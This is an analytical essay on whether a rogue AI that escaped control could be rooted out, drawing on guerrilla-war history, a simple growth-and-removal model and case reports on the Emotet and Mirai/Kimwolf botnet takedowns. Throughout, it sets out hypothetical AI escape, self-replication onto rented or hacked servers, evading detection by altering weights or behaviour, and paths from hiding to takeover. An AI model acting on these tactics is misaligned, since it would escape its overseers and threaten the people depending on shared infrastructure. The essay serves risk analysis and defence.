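# Rogue AI as a hidden insurgent: what botnet takedowns and other evidence show about rooting it out

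## The occupier analogy and its reversal

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and operators and against their intentions. Researchers and commentators dispute whether such a system could take power from humanity, and people on both sides borrow from military history. In the occupier analogy, sceptics compare the AI to a foreign army that conquers a country and then cannot hold it. In the reversed analogy, the AI is a guerrilla hiding in the world's computers, and humanity is the larger force that hunts for it but never fully removes it.

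### The AI as occupier

The American campaigns in Vietnam and Afghanistan and the Soviet campaign in Afghanistan all failed despite ample firepower. The United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam in 1969. It withdrew its last combat troops in 1973, and the government they had defended fell two years later. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 and left without subduing the countryside. American forces arrived there in 2001, drove the Taliban from power within months and stayed for twenty years, but the Taliban retook Kabul as they left.

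The sceptic's explanation is that governing a country takes the daily work of its people. They have to grow food, repair power lines and identify insurgents to the new rulers. People who hate their rulers do these things badly or not at all, and more bombing does not help. An AI that tried to rule humanity would face the same problem with eight billion people instead of a few tens of millions. It would also start out weaker than any superpower, because it has no soldiers of its own and depends on people for chips and electricity.

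Few writers have made this case about AI in full. Vietnam appears most clearly in the Libertarian Institute's *The Sapper in the Sewer* (2022), which predicts that technologically inferior humans will resist, and perhaps overcome, killing machines guided by AI. Those machines serve governments, so the essay applies to a rogue AI only by extension. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses historical cases to argue that one AI project could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else even if progress is gradual. A reply pointed out that the Americans had about that kind of lead in Afghanistan in 2001, where most of the serious weapons dated from the Soviet war, and that the invasion still ended in political defeat. Neither side of the exchange was sure what this implied for AI.

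Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), which argues against the fear of runaway machine intelligence, presents the idea humorously in its "Argument From Emus". In the 1930s, Australian soldiers hunted emus with machine guns. The emus avoided pitched battles, scattered and disappeared into the landscape, and the army lost.

Other sceptics make a similar case without the analogy to an occupying army. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* emphasises friction, the tendency of plans to go wrong in contact with other people. Its example is the failures of Vladimir Putin, who faced a determined enemy and also needed his own side to do what he wanted. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, argues that wars and elections are too complex for any intelligence to predict or control, and that a rogue AI would start with a "massive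 material disadvantage" against governments and large companies. Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, argues that each step of a takeover is harder than the last. An AI that can fool a few engineers may still be unable to capture a state, and the longer it takes, the more time people have to adjust and to build other AIs against it.

The strength of the occupier analogy depends on why the occupiers lost. A commentator published by the think tank Defense Priorities blames the length of the Afghan war on a failure to define clear goals and stick to them. If that is the main reason, the lesson is about American policy, and an AI with a settled aim need not repeat the mistake. The analogy is also limited because occupiers want a living, working country. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories, and did not care whether people lived, would not need to govern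 anyone. The analogy therefore applies to an AI that still depends on human labour. Every existing AI does, but the writers the sceptics are answering mostly have later systems in mind.

### The roles exchanged

Cegłowski's emus are an awkward example for a sceptic. They won by dispersing and hiding, and software can do both more easily than a large bird can. Spelled out, the reversed analogy runs like this:

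1. Copies are cheap. A second copy of an AI costs a file transfer and some computer time, whereas a guerrilla army has to recruit and feed each fighter.
2. The world's computers are many, and their owners watch them poorly.
3. The stronger side needs those computers for its own economy and cannot destroy them or switch them all off.
4. One surviving copy can regrow the whole population.
5. Therefore humanity cannot remove a rogue AI once it has spread.

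Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest case for the first premise in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that the developer of the first human-level system could use its training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The essay then describes how these copies might stay out of reach. They could recruit people to rent servers for them, so that the servers' location was officially human property. They could also fake normal work on a company's machines, or spread across many sites, using people's hardware at some of them without the owners' knowledge.

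In Cold Takes, Karnofsky only implicitly compares the AIs to guerrillas. His explicit parallel is with civil wars and revolutions, in which a discontented population mostly avoids doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of winning. He also concedes that if the AIs' hostility became obvious too early, people could shut down the few places that hold most of the servers and so drastically cut the AIs' numbers.

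Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, addresses the second premise in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). He says nobody could turn off an AI that had moved onto rented or hacked hardware, because either it would pay its own bills or the people paying would not know it was there. Cegłowski's Idle Words talk offers unexpected support with the line "We can't even build a secure webcam," though he is criticizing the hope of programming ethics into a machine.

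The third premise is stated most clearly in a work of fiction, Ånestrand (2025), a "rogue replication" branch of the better-known scenario *AI 2027*. In mid-2026 a capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) appears. Some users deploy it carelessly, and others release it on purpose with some cryptocurrency to get started. By November about 100,000 rogue copies are running, though this figure, like the story's other numbers, is invented. Governments cannot eliminate the copies without closing most data centres, which the economy could not withstand, so they monitor computing power and go after the most harmful copies first. The insurgency is again implicit, but the governments are in the position of an army that cannot burn down the villages it depends on.

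The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise, but writers tend to illustrate it and argue for it less than for the others. The AI researcher David Krueger, for instance, has described a scenario exercise in which the players unplugged every server and still lost to an AI hiding on a few computers. Whether one copy can regrow depends on what a copy needs.

### What an AI needs in order to exist somewhere

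A running AI is always on particular machines. Its weights make it that AI rather than some other program. They are a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, set by training. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes memory, processing power and electricity.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Rounding the weights to half a byte each cuts this to 35 gigabytes but lowers the model's quality somewhat. A good gaming computer has a graphics card with 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory, and the specialised chips in data centres have 80 or more each. Speed is a second limit. To produce each word or piece of a word, a model of the simplest design has to read all its weights once, so its maximum speed is the rate at which the hardware reads memory divided by the size of the file. An ordinary desktop reads its main memory at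 about 70 gigabytes per second, so the 140-gigabyte model would need two seconds for every piece of a word, if it fit in memory. A data-centre server with eight specialised chips is hundreds of times faster, but someone has to pay for the roughly ten kilowatts it draws, which is as much as about eight American homes use on average.

A network connection lets the AI act on the world, earn money and copy itself. Sending 140 gigabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second line takes a little over three hours.

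The weights can also sit unused on a disk, where they need no power. The file is very hard to find, and it is harmless until a person or a program runs it. Open-weight models are already stored legally on a great many drives. Nobody could delete every copy, so a hunt for a rogue AI built on such a model would have to target running copies and whatever might start new ones.

These requirements weaken the second premise. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, tells Gulf News that the idea of AI spreading from country to country faster than anyone can shut it down is "completely unrealistic", because the smartest current models need massive data centres and few places in the world can host them. That is somewhat overstated, since a data centre runs very many copies at once, and open-weight models with about a trillion weights fit on one or two eight-chip servers. But Thickstun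 is right that hardly any of the world's billions of phones, laptops and cameras could run a leading model. A highly capable AI could hide only on a much smaller set of expensive machines, whose owners have a reason to notice when something else is using them. Thickstun adds that the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models can replicate themselves on other systems. Laboratory experiments, including Anthropic's of October 2026, address that question directly.

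### Botnets

No one has had to hunt a rogue AI across the internet yet, but police forces and security companies have hunted botnets for about two decades. A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls without the owners' knowledge. The infection may arrive through an email attachment, an unpatched software flaw, or an unchanged factory password on a router or camera. The malicious software then contacts the botnet's operators and waits for orders. The servers or channels that carry these orders are called the botnet's command and control. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server, so the infected machines pass orders to one another. Operators use the machines to send spam, steal bank passwords, knock websites offline with floods of traffic, or install ransomware.

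Botnets closely resemble the reversed analogy. The hostile software runs on other people's machines in dozens of countries, and most of the owners don't know it is there. Defenders cannot destroy the machines, and often cannot legally touch them. They can cut the operators off, which is much easier than clean-up, the removal of the malicious software from every infected machine. But if defenders leave enough of the software behind, the operators may rebuild. Botnets therefore provide a practical test of premises two, three and four.

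A botnet is harder to root out than a rogue AI in one way and easier in another. Botnet software is tiny, often under a megabyte, and runs on almost anything, so it has far more places to hide than a large model has. But a botnet relies on human operators to do the planning, and the police can arrest them, while a rogue AI would do its own planning. The two may also merge. According to Gulf News, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and that a botnet of AI agents could do billions of dollars of damage.

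### Eradication, suppression and power

If all four premises are true, humanity could not achieve eradication, which means removing every working copy so that nothing is left to regrow. But the AI would not necessarily win. Humanity might still manage suppression, which means keeping the population small or harmless without removing all of it, or a surviving AI might go on to gain power. The debate often treats "we could never get rid of it" as if it meant "it would defeat us".

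Ånestrand's story separates survival from power more clearly than most arguments do. Its early rogues survive every hunt, and the hunts never eliminate the small share with destructive goals. But these rogues lack the computing power to improve themselves much, and for about a year they are only a costly and frightening nuisance. Power becomes a real possibility only when a far more capable system escapes from its developer in October 2027 and starts building its own successor. That successor eventually bargains with the United States and China, which by then have a superintelligence of their own, and gets territory in space. So even in this story, where hiding is easy, whether a surviving rogue gains power depends on how capable it is.

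The insurgents of Vietnam and Afghanistan came to power after the foreign army went home. Humans have nowhere else to withdraw to, so an AI would need another route to power. Cold Takes suggests some, such as making money from trading, recruiting human allies and researching weapons. Lee argues in Understanding AI that people could run other AIs to help them, including altered copies of the same model, so the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best one.

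Someone who relies on the occupier analogy has to show that an AI would still need human cooperation when it tried to take power. In the reversed analogy, a hidden AI need not rule anyone yet, so the sceptic must also show either that eradication is feasible or that survivors would stay weak. The other side has to show that all its premises hold for the same system, which is harder than showing that each is plausible separately. A model small enough to hide on a hacked home computer may be too weak to matter, while a stronger one may fit only where people are likely to find it. Faster chips and more efficient models narrow that gap every year, so an answer that holds in 2026 may not hold for long. Even a system that met every premise would need a way from hiding to power that defenders, with most of the world's chips and AIs of their own, failed to block. Botnet takedowns can provide a good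 deal of evidence about how often hunters reach the last copy, but much less about that final step, since the people who run botnets have mostly wanted money.

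## What makes a hidden opponent hard to root out, and how far this applies to AI

People who have fought or studied guerrilla wars broadly agree on why much stronger armies fail to wipe out guerrillas. The guerrillas live among civilians who don't give them away. They cross borders that their pursuers can't, take weapons from the enemy and recruit new fighters to replace the dead. The pursuers can commit only so much to the hunt before their own public objects. Each of these mechanisms has a counterpart in computing, but some work much better for software than for people and others much worse.

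### Hiding among the population

Mao's *On Guerrilla Warfare*, a 1937 handbook for the Chinese resistance to Japan, likens the people to water and the guerrillas to the fish that live in it. Later writers use this famous image to explain how guerrillas hide, but Mao used it to make a point about discipline. Troops who rob villagers turn them into enemies and then can't survive among them. His army's rules therefore told soldiers to return what they borrowed and to put the door back when they left a house.

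Pursuers struggle to tell who the insurgents are, which Kalyvas calls the identification problem in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. In the 1990s Britain's domestic intelligence service was spending 44% of its budget on the IRA, which had about six hundred fighters. According to Kalyvas, some civilians don't point insurgents out because they don't know who they are, but much more often they know and keep quiet out of sympathy or fear.

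A rogue AI would hide on computers whose owners don't know it is there. This gives it only the less common kind of cover, which depends on the owners' ignorance. An owner who learns of the intruder has no reason to protect it and will usually want it gone. Inspecting a computer is also easier than inspecting a villager. A guerrilla who drops his rifle looks like a farmer, but a working model takes up tens of gigabytes of memory and keeps a graphics card busy. Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) argues that states began losing to insurgents in the twentieth century largely because mechanised armies learn too little from local people. In computing, defenders use machines to gather information, and one program can check a million computers overnight, but defenders mostly have no right to run it on other people's computers.

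Mao's rule about discipline applies surprisingly well to rogue AI. A copy that works a hijacked computer hard slows it down and raises the electricity bill, so the owner investigates. A careful copy would run only while the owner is asleep, but it would then get much less done. *The Vietnam Negotiations* (Kissinger, 1969) describes a similar pattern in villages that the government ruled by day and the Viet Cong ruled by night.

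Rented servers offer a rogue AI better cover than hacked ones. The hosting company sees a paying customer, there is no victim to notice a theft, and privacy rules discourage the company from looking at what the customer runs. So a rogue AI on rented servers may be better hidden than a guerrilla, although one on hacked machines is easier to find.

Kalyvas points out that insurgents are very vulnerable once somebody identifies them, and the person who does is often one of their own. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal in its ranks than to German action. Copies of one AI that share an aim might never inform on each other. But a captured copy is a better informant than any prisoner, because defenders can run it thousands of times in staged situations and watch what it does. It won't know where the other copies are, but it has the same weights, so its behavior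 shows roughly how they make decisions.

### Sanctuary

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), a study of 89 insurgencies by the research organisation RAND, found that few survive without some kind of sanctuary, at home or across a border. Insurgents with a state sponsor won two wars for every one they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely won one for every four they lost. These are correlations, and a sponsor may well leave because the insurgents are already losing.

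For an AI, the equivalent of a foreign sanctuary is a country that ignores requests from foreign police or a hosting company that ignores complaints. Such a sanctuary has one big advantage over a jungle camp in Cambodia, which is that a copy of the AI can get there in hours and doesn't have to come back. It can send email, trade or attack from there as well as from anywhere else.

It is harder to see who would offer a rogue AI sanctuary. States that shelter guerrillas usually do so because the guerrillas hurt a rival and leave the host alone, and a host would have no assurance that a rogue AI would do the same. Some government might still take one in because it hoped to use the AI or didn't believe the warnings. Weak policing alone seems to help less, since Connable and Libicki found that sanctuary improved insurgents' chances only when the host gave it voluntarily. A lawless country with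 no data centres would also have little hardware to run a large model on.

### Supply and replacements

According to the translator's introduction to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mao Tse-tung on Guerrilla Warfare*, "the enemy is the principal source of weapons, equipment, and ammunition" for guerrillas. Mao wrote that he had a claim on the output of the arsenals of London, and that the enemy's transport corps would deliver it.

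A rogue AI would depend on its enemy even more than a guerrilla does, because it would have to steal or buy all its computing power from people. Unlike a captured rifle, which a guerrilla can carry away, a captured server stays in its owner's building and runs on its owner's electricity, so the owner can unplug it at any time. Risk researchers' estimates of money and computing power bear on whether a population of rogue AIs could earn or steal enough to keep itself going.

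Supply may matter more than concealment. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) summarises a study of 30 insurgencies between 1978 and 2008. It distinguishes the population's sympathy from tangible support, meaning recruits, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary. The two usually went together, but when they diverged, the side with tangible support won.

The Chinese Communists were nearly destroyed in this way. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government launched four failed campaigns against their bases from 1930 on. In 1933 its troops instead advanced slowly, emptied the villages and built hundreds of blockhouses, small forts placed so that each could cover its neighbours. This cut the Communists off from the peasants who had supplied their food and information, and they escaped only by marching almost 6,000 miles to another part of the country. The obvious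 parallel for AI is to control the supply of powerful chips, which would let a defender leave most of the world's laptops alone. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are, and the owners of large machines would have to account for what runs on them.

The AI's greatest advantage over human insurgents is in replacing losses. When an experienced guerrilla officer dies, the successor has to relearn what the officer knew. A new copy of an AI starts with all the model's knowledge, and deleting a copy destroys only the memories it had not yet passed on.

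Harsh measures against guerrillas tend to produce more guerrillas. RAND found that repression often won a phase of a war, but that in a large majority of those cases the government went on to lose. Defenders against a rogue AI don't have this problem, because deleting software doesn't lead angry relatives to join the fight. They can be as ruthless as they like with the copies, and need to be careful only about what they do to people's machines in the process.

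### What the stronger side can afford

At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, the American force there was less than 0.25 per cent of the American population. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, uses this figure to show that the limits on the stronger side were political. The insurgents could not invade the United States, so the war was necessarily "limited" for the Americans, one concern among many, while it was "total" for the Vietnamese fighting them. The war took lives, and money the American public wanted for other things, until the government could no longer continue it. Mack adds that this does not apply when the survival of both sides is at stake, because both then have a reason to mobilise fully and quarrels at home matter less.

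In the reversed analogy, the limit comes from humanity's dependence on the internet. Hospitals, payments and food deliveries all run on the machines where the AI is hiding. This seems at first to be a tighter constraint than any occupier's, because closing a data centre may stop voters' wages the same day, whereas bombing a distant forest does little direct harm to voters at home.

But the limit would depend on how afraid people were. A government that believed its country's survival was at stake would accept damage that it would never accept to catch a gang of fraudsters. A rogue AI is easiest to remove when it has few copies and has done little harm, but that is also when governments will fight only a limited war against it. Mack's asymmetry could therefore apply in full during the early months, when it matters most, even though humanity's survival was at risk all along.

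### Winning by not losing

In an article on Vietnam written shortly before he became President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger called it a cardinal maxim of guerrilla war that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", whereas the conventional army loses if it does not win. People who think a rogue AI would be unbeatable could apply the maxim directly, arguing that the AI only has to survive and is very good at it.

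Kissinger's reason for the maxim doesn't apply to rogue AI, however. He argues that American victories counted for little unless they prepared the way for the troops to go home. Their opponents, who were already at home, only had to keep enough strength to control the population once the Americans lost patience. Surviving was enough to win because the Americans were going to leave.

Humanity fighting a rogue AI would be more like a government fighting rebels on its own soil than a foreign army that can go home, because people cannot leave their own computers. If the AI survived for ten years, people would still own nearly all the machines and would not hand over the data centres. Governments fighting at home can hold out for a long time. *How Insurgencies End* found that the median insurgency lasted ten years and that governments tended to do slightly better the longer a war went on. It rejects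 the idea that insurgents win simply by outlasting the state.

Estimates of how often insurgents win vary. Stoker's *Six Reasons Insurgencies Lose* cites a database in which insurgents won 41% of 63 insurgencies since the Second World War. In RAND's set of 30, governments won only eight. The difference probably comes from which wars were included and how compromise settlements were treated. Neither count supports the belief that a surviving insurgency always wins.

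The Marine Corps edition's introduction distinguishes a resistance movement, which ends when the invader leaves, from a revolutionary movement, which ends only when it has replaced the government or the government has destroyed it. The reversed analogy makes the AI the revolutionary. The analogy gets its rhetorical force from Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the stronger side was foreign. But the AI would have to do much more than survive, because it would have to replace the government, as Mao replaced Chiang's.

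An endless hunt would still take effort, and people might decide to stop defending some systems. They could treat the public internet as unsafe and keep anything important off it. Kissinger thought the Americans would have bargained better with complete control of 60% of Vietnam than with 60% control of all of it. The same reasoning supports suppression in computing, where defenders would keep complete control of the large data centres and tolerate some infected home computers.

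### Insurgent first, occupier later

A guerrilla force that survives may grow into a regular army. In lectures from 1938, printed in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao divides the war against Japan into three stages. In the first, the enemy advances. The second is a stalemate in which guerrilla war becomes the main form of fighting and wears the enemy down. Mao calls this the most trying period and the pivotal one. In the third, the Chinese counter-attack, with regular armies as the main force and guerrillas supporting them. The Marine Corps edition describes a similar sequence for revolutions: a movement organises in remote bases, expands, and then turns much of its guerrilla force into an army that can fight open battles.

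So a rogue AI could hide until it had the money, allies or technology to win in some other way. This is the best answer to the point about withdrawal.

Mao's conditions were demanding, though. China already had a large regular army, a vast territory and a big population, and he said its own strength would not be enough without foreign help and changes inside Japan. A hidden AI starts with none of these. The introduction to the Marine Corps edition warns that there is "very little hope" of destroying a revolutionary movement that has survived its first phase and has the sympathy of perhaps 15 to 25% of the population. An AI on stolen servers has survived without anyone's sympathy, and it would have to get support in some other way.

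Insurgents sometimes win without building a big army. In the summer of 1958 the Cuban government sent 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers against about 300 full-time guerrillas under Fidel Castro. After a few well-publicised defeats the soldiers began to desert, then to change sides, and by the end of the year the government had collapsed. Connable and Libicki note that such collapses speed up and that observers at the time often miss the start. An AI might aim for something similar by persuading people, or the AI systems that the defenders rely on, to stop resisting it, and a defender who counted only the rogue copies would get no warning.

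However it came into the open, the AI would have to take and hold sites such as power stations, chip factories and data centres, and it could no longer escape when people attacked them. The sceptics' comparison with an occupier would then apply again, including the question of who would do the work. The two analogies are compatible, because the same AI could be an insurgent first and an occupier later. An AI that still needed human labour would have to defend these sites and also get people to work for it. One with enough robots would only have to defend them, and it could choose when to stop hiding.

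### A model of growth and removal

Whether hunters can keep up with a spreading population is partly a matter of arithmetic. The simplest model is

N(t) = N0 exp((b − d)t)

where t is the time in days, N(t) is the number of running copies at time t, and N0 is the number at the start. The spread rate b is the number of new copies that each existing copy makes per day, on average. The removal rate d is the corresponding rate at which defenders remove copies, and exp is the exponential function. If b is larger than d the population grows without limit, and if d is larger it shrinks.

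Suppose, for illustration, that the population doubles every five days when nobody interferes. Then b is ln 2 divided by 5, or about 0.139 per day, so the population grows roughly 15% a day and one copy becomes about a million in 100 days. Laboratory experiments give a better idea of how fast a real replicator might multiply.

To stop the growth, defenders have to remove copies at the same rate, which works out at about 13% of the remaining copies every day. Results change quickly on either side of that figure:

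| Share of copies removed each day | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 5 days |
| 5% | Doubles every 8 days |
| 10% | Doubles every 21 days |
| 13% | Stays about level |
| 17% | Shrinks by a net 5% a day; a million copies take about nine months to reach one |
| 25% | A million copies take about three months to reach one |
| 50% | A million copies take about 25 days to reach one |

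A single strike reduces the population only temporarily. If defenders remove 99% of the copies in one day and then stop, the population returns to its old size in about 33 days. Removing 99.9% delays the recovery by less than 17 more days. But defenders who could repeat the 99% strike every month or so would hold the population down indefinitely, and this suppression might be all they need.

The long tail of a decline matches real insurgencies, which according to Connable and Libicki tend to fade at a slowing rate. It also makes success hard to recognise. "Reaching one" in the table means that the average number of copies has fallen to one. The actual number could be zero or several, because chance determines whether the last few copies survive. If copies spread and disappear independently of one another, there is about a three in four chance that none are left after nine months of 17% daily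 removal. Defenders who want 99% confidence must continue for another two months.

Chance also weakens the claim that one surviving copy can regrow the whole population. If defenders keep removing 10% of copies a day, which is too little to stop a large population, a lone copy's line still has about a 76% chance of dying out. With ten survivors, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about 6%. These odds hold only while removals continue, so even a lone copy becomes dangerous if defenders stop.

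So far, the model assumes that defenders can eventually find every copy. If half the copies are hidden on any given day, defenders must remove about 24% of the visible copies each day, instead of 13%, to stop the growth, which is hard but perhaps not hopeless.

If some copies stay hidden permanently, defenders cannot bring the total to zero, however fast they remove the rest. If one new copy in ten lands on a machine that defenders can never check, the hidden copies still double every 50 days, even if defenders destroy all the others as soon as they appear. If only one in a hundred lands out of reach, doubling takes 500 days, which gives defenders time to find a way in. Eradication therefore depends less on how many copies are hidden today than on whether the AI has a sanctuary, a place that stays hidden permanently.

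Growth also has a limit, because only so many machines can run the model, and free ones become harder to find as the AI fills them up. If K is the number of suitable machines, we can account for this by multiplying the spread rate by (1 − N/K), the share that is still free. The population then levels off at K(1 − d/b). With a million suitable machines and 10% daily removal, it settles at about 240,000 copies instead of growing forever.

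Besides hunting for copies, defenders can lower the ceiling by securing suitable machines. If copies find new machines by searching for them, securing half of the suitable ones also halves the spread rate, because half of the searches that would have succeeded now fail. The break-even removal rate drops from 13% a day to about 7%. Removing 10% of copies a day, which previously left 240,000 running, would now slowly wipe them out.

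In practice, all of these rates would change over time. Researchers have measured how quickly botnets grow back after a takedown, though botnet software is much smaller than a rogue AI would be.

### How copies differ from guerrillas

Copies of an AI are nearly identical, so once defenders learn to recognise one, they may be able to recognise them all. Guerrilla bands may have little in common, so destroying one doesn't help much against another. In the model, recognising every copy would raise the removal rate for the whole population at once, and the table shows how much difference a jump from 10% to 50% would make. Searching for an exact match on the file is easy to defeat, since changing a few of the billions of weights alters the file but hardly affects how the AI behaves. The AI's memory use, steady load on the chips and habits of behaviour are much harder to disguise. The same trap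 may also work on every copy.

Copies of the AI that detect losses among themselves can rewrite their software, move to other kinds of machines or retrain themselves slightly, and the removal rate then falls again. But copies that have changed enough to escape detection by a shared signature may no longer have quite the same goals.

An AI agent can get around the problem of its bulk by copying only the few small files that hold its instructions and memories, and sending its questions over the internet to a model that some company runs. Such a copy fits almost anywhere, so K becomes enormous. But it depends on an account with that company, which can watch the traffic and close the account. As open-weight models improve, these agents could switch to using them on servers that no cautious company controls.

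Arrest deters people, but a similar threat has limited use against copies of an AI, since an AI that cares about a goal loses little when one copy disappears and thousands of others carry on. Defenders would have to threaten the whole population of copies or offer it something it wants.

Copies of a rogue AI may also coordinate better than guerrillas. *How Insurgencies End* found that unified hierarchies outperform loose networks, but guerrillas often have to operate as loose networks because they can't communicate safely. Copies with the same weights could guess what the others will do without sending a message. Defenders with a captured copy could make the same guesses, although each copy's separate memories would gradually make it harder for defenders and other copies to predict.

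A rogue AI could also wait more easily than human insurgents can. Peru defeated the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, in 1992, and it re-emerged ten years later. People who wait that long grow old or lose interest, but an AI stored as a file on a disk does not. However, defenses would improve while it waited. A copy of a 2026 model restarted in 2031 would face five years of security patches, and the AI systems looking for it would be five years ahead.

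## Case reports: takedowns of centrally controlled botnets

Anyone who takes down a centrally controlled botnet's command servers can stop the whole network without touching a victim's computer. Police and security companies have been doing this for well over a decade. Two of their best-known targets are Emotet, which infected office computers through email, and the line of botnets that began with Mirai, which infects cameras, routers and television boxes. Both came back in some form, and how they did so is evidence about whether a rogue AI could do the same.

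### How a takedown works

Investigators begin by mapping the infrastructure. They capture a sample of the malicious software, run it on an isolated machine and see which servers it contacts for commands. Operators expect this and change servers often, so the software needs a way to find the current ones. Devices infected with Aisuru, one of Mirai's descendants, looked up a text record attached to an ordinary internet domain and decoded a list of server addresses from it. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* explains how the security company's researchers decoded the same record and followed the operators' moves almost in real time.

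Next the investigators need court orders. A warrant to seize a server is valid only in the country where the server stands, and seizing a domain requires the cooperation of whoever administers it, so a large operation involves judges in several countries. The police then try to act everywhere at once, because operators who keep even one working channel can use it to send the infected machines a new list of addresses. Piecemeal blocking achieved little against Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* (2026) reports that the American network company Lumen blocked more than 550 command servers of the two botnets in four months, but that Kimwolf's operators had replacements running within hours each time.

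Defenders who control a domain can also point it at their own server, which is called sinkholing. The infected machines then connect to that server, so the defenders can count them and pass their addresses to internet providers. A provider may warn the customer or quarantine the connection. But the software stays on the machine, and the operators can control it again if they regain the channel.

Police arrest the operators if they can reach them. In a few cases they also send an order through the captured control channel that makes the infected machines delete the malware. This is the only step that cleans up machines on a large scale, and it works only if the machines accept the order as genuine. It is also legally awkward, because the police are changing files on the computers of people they don't suspect of any crime, often in other countries.

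### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. Its operators later found a better business in selling other criminals access to infected computers. The victim received an email with a Word document, perhaps a fake invoice, and if he allowed the document's macros (small programs embedded in it) to run, they installed Emotet. It then spread to other machines in the same office. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint statement with Europol, several hundred servers around the world ran the network. Some managed infected computers, while others spread the software or served paying customers. The operators divided the work this way partly to make a takedown harder.

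On 27 January 2021, authorities from eight countries announced that they had taken control of these servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers were infected at some point between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. The number infected on any one day was lower.

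Besides switching servers off, the police replaced the Emotet software on those in their own jurisdictions with a file they had written. Infected computers downloaded this file during a routine Emotet update and could then no longer communicate with Emotet's operators. The file did not affect other malicious software that Emotet had already installed. Many of the servers that distributed Emotet were hacked websites whose owners did not know, so the FBI had to notify more than 20 American hosting companies and the authorities of more than 50 countries.

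The file also uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. Germany's federal police led this part of the operation. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers at roughly one million. The command deleted the services Emotet ran under and the setting that restarted it, but left other files alone. It was unclear whether it covered machines in the United States. Still, the cleanup came about as close to eradication as anyone could hope for with a network of that size. WaterISAC titled its 2021 notice to American water utilities *Emotet Effectively Exhausted*, and that seemed a reasonable conclusion at the time.

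Emotet returned in mid-November. Police had arrested two people in January, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021), but others were evidently free and still had the code. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) quotes researchers who saw new command servers appear after ten months of inactivity. At first the operators sent no spam and instead relied on the gang behind TrickBot, another botnet, to install Emotet on machines that TrickBot already controlled.

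TrickBot had survived an earlier takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), at the security company Check Point, report counting more than 140,000 victims in the eleven months after defenders took down 94% of its core servers in October 2020. Emotet had spread TrickBot in earlier years, and the April 2021 order to remove Emotet left TrickBot in place on machines infected with both.

The simple model of growth and removal leaves out this kind of regrowth. In the model, a population that reaches zero stays at zero. The number of machines infected with Emotet may well have been close to zero by the summer of 2021, but that didn't prevent its return, because the new population didn't grow from surviving infections. People who had the program and a way to distribute it started again.

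They didn't fully recover what they had lost. *Emotet Redux*, from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, counts about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries after the return, less than a tenth of the earlier total. Emotet then sent spam in bursts through 2022. That year Microsoft began to block macros in documents from the internet by default. Emotet depended on those macros, and after a few more campaigns in early 2023 it went largely quiet. No new takedown preceded this. The operators have never explained why they stopped, but Microsoft's change may have done more lasting damage than the seizure of several hundred servers.

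### From Mirai to Kimwolf

Mirai appeared in 2016 and spread to cameras, routers and similar devices, mostly by trying factory passwords. Its operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Its creators published the source code that autumn. Three men pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017, but by then anyone could download and modify the code. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* cites two researchers who had sorted more than 21,000 samples into 116 branches by 2023.

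The branches compete for the same badly protected devices, so a takedown of one can help another. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced charges against an Oregon man accused of running RapperBot. Clubic reports that in September the daily number of machines contacting Aisuru's servers rose from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 within days. The timing suggests that Aisuru picked up devices RapperBot had lost, although Aisuru was spreading fast anyway.

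In October Aisuru's operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant for Android television boxes. Kimwolf got past home routers by abusing residential proxy services, companies that send their customers' traffic through ordinary people's home connections. It had about 800,000 machines by mid-October and later more than two million. On 2 January 2026 a small security firm, Synthient, published the weakness Kimwolf exploited. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets then copied the method. Two of them, JackSkid and Mossad, averaged over 150,000 and over 100,000 victims a day in early March, according to Lumen's figures in The Hacker News (2026).

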